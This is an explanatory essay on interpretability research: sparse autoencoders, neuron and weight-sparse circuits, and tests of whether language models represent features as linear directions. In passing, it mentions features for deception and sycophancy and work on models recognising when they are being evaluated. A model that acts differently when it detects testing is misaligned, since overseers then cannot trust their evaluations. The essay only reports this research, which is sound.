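Researchers who wanted units with clearer meanings could train a model to have monosemantic neurons or look for better directions in an ordinary model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic began with the first approach in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained models in which only a few neurons, and in some cases only one, could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

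Training can favour a neuron with two meanings even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the second neuron. Superposition also produces polysemantic neurons, but finding one doesn't prove that superposition caused it.

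#### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders, which leave the model itself unchanged. Given a layer's activations x, the autoencoder works as follows:

1. It subtracts a constant vector b from x.
2. An encoder computes the strength of each feature in the dictionary, f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W is a table of weights and c a list of biases. The ReLU sets most of the strengths to zero.
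3. A decoder multiplies each feature's strength by its direction and adds up the results, giving x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Training adjusts all these weights, biases and directions to make the squared difference between x and x̂ small, plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + …

The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than neurons can describe the same activations in many ways. For example, a layer might have two neurons and three directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with b at zero. The activations (2, 0) then equal 2 times the first direction, but they also equal 3 times the first plus 1 times each of the others. The strengths add up to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty.

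This recovers the right features only if few of them are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an independent study, points out that superposition depends on the same condition. A model gains nothing by overlapping features that are common enough to interfere with one another.

#### Arabic script and 4,095 other features

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained their main autoencoder on 8 billion sets of activations and gave it 4,096 features.

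One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when it is strongly active. No single neuron matches this feature. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons have substantial weights in the feature's direction.

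The researchers also tested the feature's effect on the model's output, which is a partly independent check because they trained the autoencoder only on activations. When they removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. When they fixed features at high values, the model generated text that matched the features' interpretations. These tests cover two of the senses of linearity, downstream reading and steering.

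One of the researchers rated samples without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. The samples covered the whole range of activations, to avoid the bias of looking only at top examples. The rater considered features or neurons that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron. Goh and colleagues judged most of the CLIP neurons they sampled interpretable, but the two studies' standards differed too much to compare image and text models directly.

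The ratings came from one person closely involved in the research and covered only 162 features and neurons, but automated tests gave similar results. Anthropic's model Claude wrote descriptions of features and neurons, then used them to predict which tokens each one promotes. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. In a second model with different starting weights, the best match for a typical feature had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron.

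A dictionary's features could also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To check this, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder. Many of the new features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. Training must therefore have created much of the structure they found in the original model.

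Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that using a one-layer model favours linear features. Its MLP layer affects the logits almost linearly, with no other neurons in between. A deeper model could compute more complicated functions of the activations.

#### A larger model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. According to an online summary, they trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so inspecting its individual coordinates was not a promising alternative.

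The best-known result is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues recount that increasing its activation steered the model towards writing about the bridge. They also list features for security vulnerabilities, sycophancy and deception among the study's examples of linear representations. The steering result shows that a direction found without labels can control what a large model writes about. It is less informative about whether all of the model's features are directions, and Lee and colleagues include the study among those that assume linearity to justify their methods.

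### What sparse autoencoders miss

The main autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* recovered 79 percent of the MLP layer's contribution to predicting text, meaning that replacing the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's version hurt predictions 21 percent as much as removing the layer did. An autoencoder with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent. Bricken and colleagues warn that these percentages may overstate how well the method works, because each further gain is likely to require more and more features.

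There may also be no natural number of features to look for. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Larger dictionaries split base64 further. Splitting can be informative, since the researchers had not expected the model to distinguish base64 that encodes text, but it also means that what counts as one feature depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

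Features can also miss cases they should cover. The Arabic feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, cite later work on splitting and absorption, two related problems in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. They also note that the part of the activations the dictionary fails to reproduce is uninterpretable, and that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse autoencoders.

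These failures count against sparse autoencoders more than against linear features. If a linear probe trained on labels detects a feature that the dictionary lacks, that feature is still linearly readable. The unexplained remainder could contain nonlinear features, but it could equally contain rare directions or errors from poor training.

### A second look at neurons

Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Earlier comparisons often used the output of an MLP layer, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves in Llama 3.1 8B, which made the circuits they found about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs.

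They tested the circuits on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have" and not "has". In one test, they kept the small set of neurons in the circuit and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. In another, they replaced only the neurons in the circuit. When they used an improved method to estimate each neuron's influence, keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing those neurons almost eliminated it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance.

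In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were meaningful. These formed six groups, for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

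This shows that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each has a single meaning. The two neurons in the "Dallas" group have descriptions that mention mainly Houston and various places in Texas, and one in the "say Austin" group is associated with words ending in "un". The groups are easier to interpret than some of their members. A neuron that matters for verb agreement may also do something unrelated in other text, which a test on four sentence patterns would not reveal. Similarly, some of the 28 neurons that do most of one layer's addition in the same model can be interpreted only as parts of a group.

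### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also tried to train models that are easier to interpret. They mainly limited the number of connections, whereas Bricken and colleagues had limited how many neurons could be active. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which makes a model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

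The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the full circuit for it has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

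Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It represents the depth by the strength of one coordinate of the residual stream, as expected if features are linear in the scaling sense. The circuit computes this strength by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

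Even here, only some of the neurons and other units in the circuits had a single meaning across all the training data. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally useful, or that their models were not wide enough. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

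The results show that how a model is trained strongly affects how readable its neurons are, but they are only indirect evidence about ordinary models. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to reach the same ability. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, and used linear maps to translate changes in the sparse model's activations into changes in the ordinary model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

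### A shift towards practical aims

Anthropic's interpretability team writes on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally, and that it strives to change this. Nanda's team has adopted a more practical aim, which Nanda described in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a move towards tasks that test progress on safety problems in current models. One influence was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, or whether a model recognises that it is being tested, in Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

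This change is weak evidence against linear features. Even if every feature were a direction, a complete account would require finding millions of them and working out how they interact. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits, and each took a researcher about a day. The circuits were in small models designed to be readable, and the tasks were chosen because they seemed simple.

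## Features that no single direction represents

A single clear exception would refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are directions. To establish one, researchers must show both that a linear test fails and that they tested for the right feature. An early candidate came from a model trained on the board game Othello, but the model's representation of the board turned out to be linear.

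### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games written as lists of moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, although its training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board.

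The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 percent. When the researchers edited the activations until this nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board. The model therefore seemed to use a nonlinear representation.

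*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned this conclusion by relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. This raised the accuracy of linear probes to about 99 percent in the later layers.

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and which colour the current player has. Let m be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when the current player is black and −1 when the current player is white. A disc is black when m × t is 1, and no weighted sum of m and t always has the same sign as that product. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe trained in the usual way on m and t does no better than chance on a disc's colour. It could still identify empty squares, which made up about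 half the total. If it got all of those and half of the discs right, it would score 75 percent, almost exactly what the black-and-white probes scored in most layers.

Further evidence supported these labels, though relabelling a feature after a failed test could by itself be just an excuse. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations also changed the predicted moves as if a disc had flipped. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors before the edit and 0.10 after it, about as few as with the nonlinear method. However, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that in one-layer versions the board was linearly readable but did not influence the choice of move.

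### Tokens stored by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case where changing the labels did not reveal a linear representation. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process one token at a time and store all their memory in one vector. At each step, gates control how much of each entry in the vector is overwritten. The networks had to repeat a list of up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30. During repetition, each token a network produced became its next input. Networks of every size solved the task, though the smallest was only 95 percent accurate.

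The researchers first tested whether each position in the list has its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). They learned a rotation of the memory vector and assigned the rotated coordinates to positions. If the third position has its own subspace, copying its coordinates from another list's memory should change only the third token in the output. They then repeated the test with pairs of neighbouring tokens as the features. The table shows how often these two methods, and a third based on size, produced the intended list.

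| Entries in the memory vector | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each neighbouring pair | Token vectors scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

New labels revealed a linear representation in networks with 256 memory entries, as in Othello-GPT, but not in networks with 64. The networks' gates may explain the difference. In the largest networks, different entries stopped changing at different times, which reserved some entries for each position. In the 64-entry networks, all the gates closed gradually together, so the network stored each token at a smaller size than the one before.

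Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. In a toy version they built, each token enters at 0.4 times the size of the previous one. Suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The list A, B, B then becomes

(1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.56)

A has the larger entry, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.56). B now has the larger entry, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.4). That leaves (0, 0.16), so it outputs B again.

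No single direction represents the second token. For every list of three tokens, the two entries of the vector add up to 1.56, so all eight lists lie on one straight line. Their order along it is AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB, BAA, BAB, BBA, BBB. A threshold can separate the lists that start with A from those that start with B, because the first token changes once in this order. The second token changes three times, so no single threshold can separate the lists with A in second place from those with B.

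To test for onions in the real networks, the researchers learned one vector for each token and a rule for how its size depends on position. They replaced a token by subtracting its scaled vector and adding that of the new token. This worked 87 percent of the time in the 64-entry networks, but only 21 percent of the time when they fixed the parameters that control how size changes with position.

The onion method also works on large networks that do have a subspace for each position, so its success does not prove that a network uses an onion. The failure of the linear tests is just as important, and a control experiment strengthens that evidence. The researchers trained other 64-entry networks that did not receive their own outputs and so could not peel off layers. In these networks, swapping the subspaces for pairs worked 95 percent of the time and the onion method only 41 percent, so the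 linear test can succeed in networks of this size.

The onion refutes the strong form for these small networks, because they use the second token even though it has no direction or subspace of its own. Their memory can still be a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of token and position, so it fits definitions of linearity that require only addition. Linear decoding fails, and so does scaling, because making a token's vector larger moves the token towards the front of the list instead of making it more strongly present.

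It is unclear how much this matters for language models. Onion representations suit lists that a network reads back in order, but they don't allow access to an arbitrary position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since transformers also store many features in limited space, but they did not test this.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, although its input doesn't give the length of each token, and compare the count with the width of earlier lines. If a 50-character line already holds 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum", the model should break the line, because the word and the space before it need nine characters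 and only eight remain.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. Removing the subspace these dimensions span had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the subspace's contents with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, so the model uses the curve.

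A linear probe also explains 98.5 percent of the variance in the count, so the count would qualify as an ordinary linear feature if decoding were the only test. The curve matters because of how later layers use it.

#### Comparing two curves

An attention head transforms vectors with its weights, then compares them by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. At each line break, a second curve represents the width of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This sum is then largest when the line is nearly full, and the head attends to the earlier line break.

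The head could not make this comparison if the count and the width were each stored as a number along a single direction. The product of a count of 47 and a width of 50 is 2,350, but the product of the same count and a width of 100 is 4,700, even though that line is less than half full. The comparison works if each character is instead a step of 2 degrees around a circle and the head rotates the counts forward by three steps. The product is then the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is 1 for a width of 50 and −0.17 for a width of 100. The same rotation works for any width. Small networks trained on modular addition also score possible answers by the cosine of an angle.

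The real curve is more complicated than a circle. The first head described gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different rotations. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that do not.

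A straight line would also make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. With 150 equal steps along one direction, the vector for the last count would be 150 times as long as the first. Transformers rescale their vectors to a standard length, which would remove much of that difference. Vectors along a curve can have similar lengths and still point in different directions. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would also work but would take 150 dimensions.

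#### The cost of using separate directions

In a dictionary of learned directions, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that are each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and the ten together reproduce the curve quite accurately, with only slight kinks. The researchers compare these features to InceptionV1's curve detectors, which also divide a continuous range among several units.

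Separate features make the explanation more complex, because a researcher has to describe how each count feature interacts with each width feature, when the head in fact performs a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They also acknowledge that they made little progress with probes and patching alone, partly because they began with one-dimensional probes, and that the separate features led them to the curve.

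### Widening the hypothesis to subspaces

Those who think the hypothesis survives such cases replace directions with subspaces. Modell and colleagues write a model's activations as

ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

where each ρ is the strength of a feature and each v is a vector of length one in that feature's subspace. In the original hypothesis, v is fixed. In the wider form, it can move. For a colour feature, ρ would measure how strongly colour is present and v would show which colour it is. The circles for days, the number helix and the character count all fit this description.

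Engels and colleagues, who found the circles, argue that their version of the linear representation hypothesis is stricter than the original. The original could already describe any circle as the sum of two one-dimensional features, a cosine and a sine. Their version also requires features to be irreducible and the subspaces of different features to be nearly perpendicular.

The main objection is that a hypothesis this broad may exclude very little. A layer with 1,000 neurons is itself a 1,000-dimensional subspace, so every feature fits the hypothesis unless the number of dimensions is limited. Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection to the weak form.

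Much of this dispute disappears if one says which version is at stake.

| Case | Each feature has one direction | Each feature has a subspace of a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Holds with the labels "mine" and "yours" | Holds |
| Days, months and numbers | Fails for the day, month or number as a whole | Holds |
| Character count | Fails as an account of how the model uses the count, though one direction predicts it well | Holds |
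| Onion in small GRUs | Fails | Fails |

None of these cases counts against the weak form. The wider form is a substantive claim when the number of dimensions is small. The 150 average vectors for character counts could have spanned 149 dimensions, so it is informative that six contain nearly all their variance.

Lee and colleagues also describe a result from Merullo and colleagues, who tried to predict the activations for one item from those for a related item with a linear map. This worked for relations whose items often appear together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. The failure shows only that a particular linear map is missing. It does not fit in the table because nobody has identified how the model represents these relations instead.

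#### Predicting the shape of the curve

Modell and colleagues predict the shape a feature takes inside a subspace. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. They first assume that each value corresponds to its own direction, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The dates of the year should then form a closed loop, and the years of a century should form an open curve. In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 lay along the curve in nearly their true order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

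The second assumption is that if two values are a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors is about 1 − cd² for some constant c. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so here it is about 2cd². A small step d between values therefore becomes a step of about √(2c) × d in activation space. These steps add up, so length along the curve is proportional to distance between the values, however much the curve bends.

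Bending a feature's representation into extra dimensions can help later layers. If a model stores only a number z, a weighted sum of the stored coordinates can only rise or fall steadily with z. If it also stores z², the weighted sum 2cz − z² peaks at z = c for any chosen c, so later layers could detect a particular value with a linear operation.

These predictions can fail, but the one about distances is hard to refute because researchers choose how to measure distance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for higher character counts cover wider ranges, which suggests that the step from 140 to 141 characters is shorter than the step from 10 to 11. That contradicts the prediction if distance means the difference in characters, but perhaps not if it means the percentage difference. Nanda and colleagues describe the same problem using a hypothetical neuron that represents the square of the distance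 between two objects, which could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second label might be more natural for a model of gravity, since gravity depends on the square of the distance.

### Why nonlinear methods can fit anything

Researchers could also search for features with more flexible methods that don't assume linearity, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can make a test meaningless. The paper studies a general version of the swapping test that Csordás and colleagues used. A researcher transforms a layer's activations, swaps some of the transformed coordinates between two inputs and reverses the transformation. If the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts, the researcher concludes that the network implements that algorithm. Using a rotation as the transformation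 assumes that the algorithm's variables are represented in linear subspaces.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the transformation can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that some setting of each layer can produce any output. Roughly, a flexible enough transformation can recover the input from the activations and arrange the coordinates to give whatever result the algorithm requires.

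Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that could not do the task at all. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with the other name. Nonlinear transformations passed the test 100 percent of the time, even on models with random weights. Linear transformations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues thought this might favour the linear hypothesis but could not justify it formally.

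Testing on new kinds of input provides some protection, since the nonlinear transformations did poorly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear transformations when there is reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a transformation's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no agreed way to do this.

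The onion method is much more restricted than the transformations in the proof, since it allows only one vector per token and a simple rule for size. It succeeded only 41 percent of the time on the 64-entry control networks, so it does not fit every network. But it succeeded at least 92 percent of the time on those with 256 or more entries, which had linear subspaces for each position. The evidence for onions is therefore convincing only in the smallest networks, where the linear methods failed.
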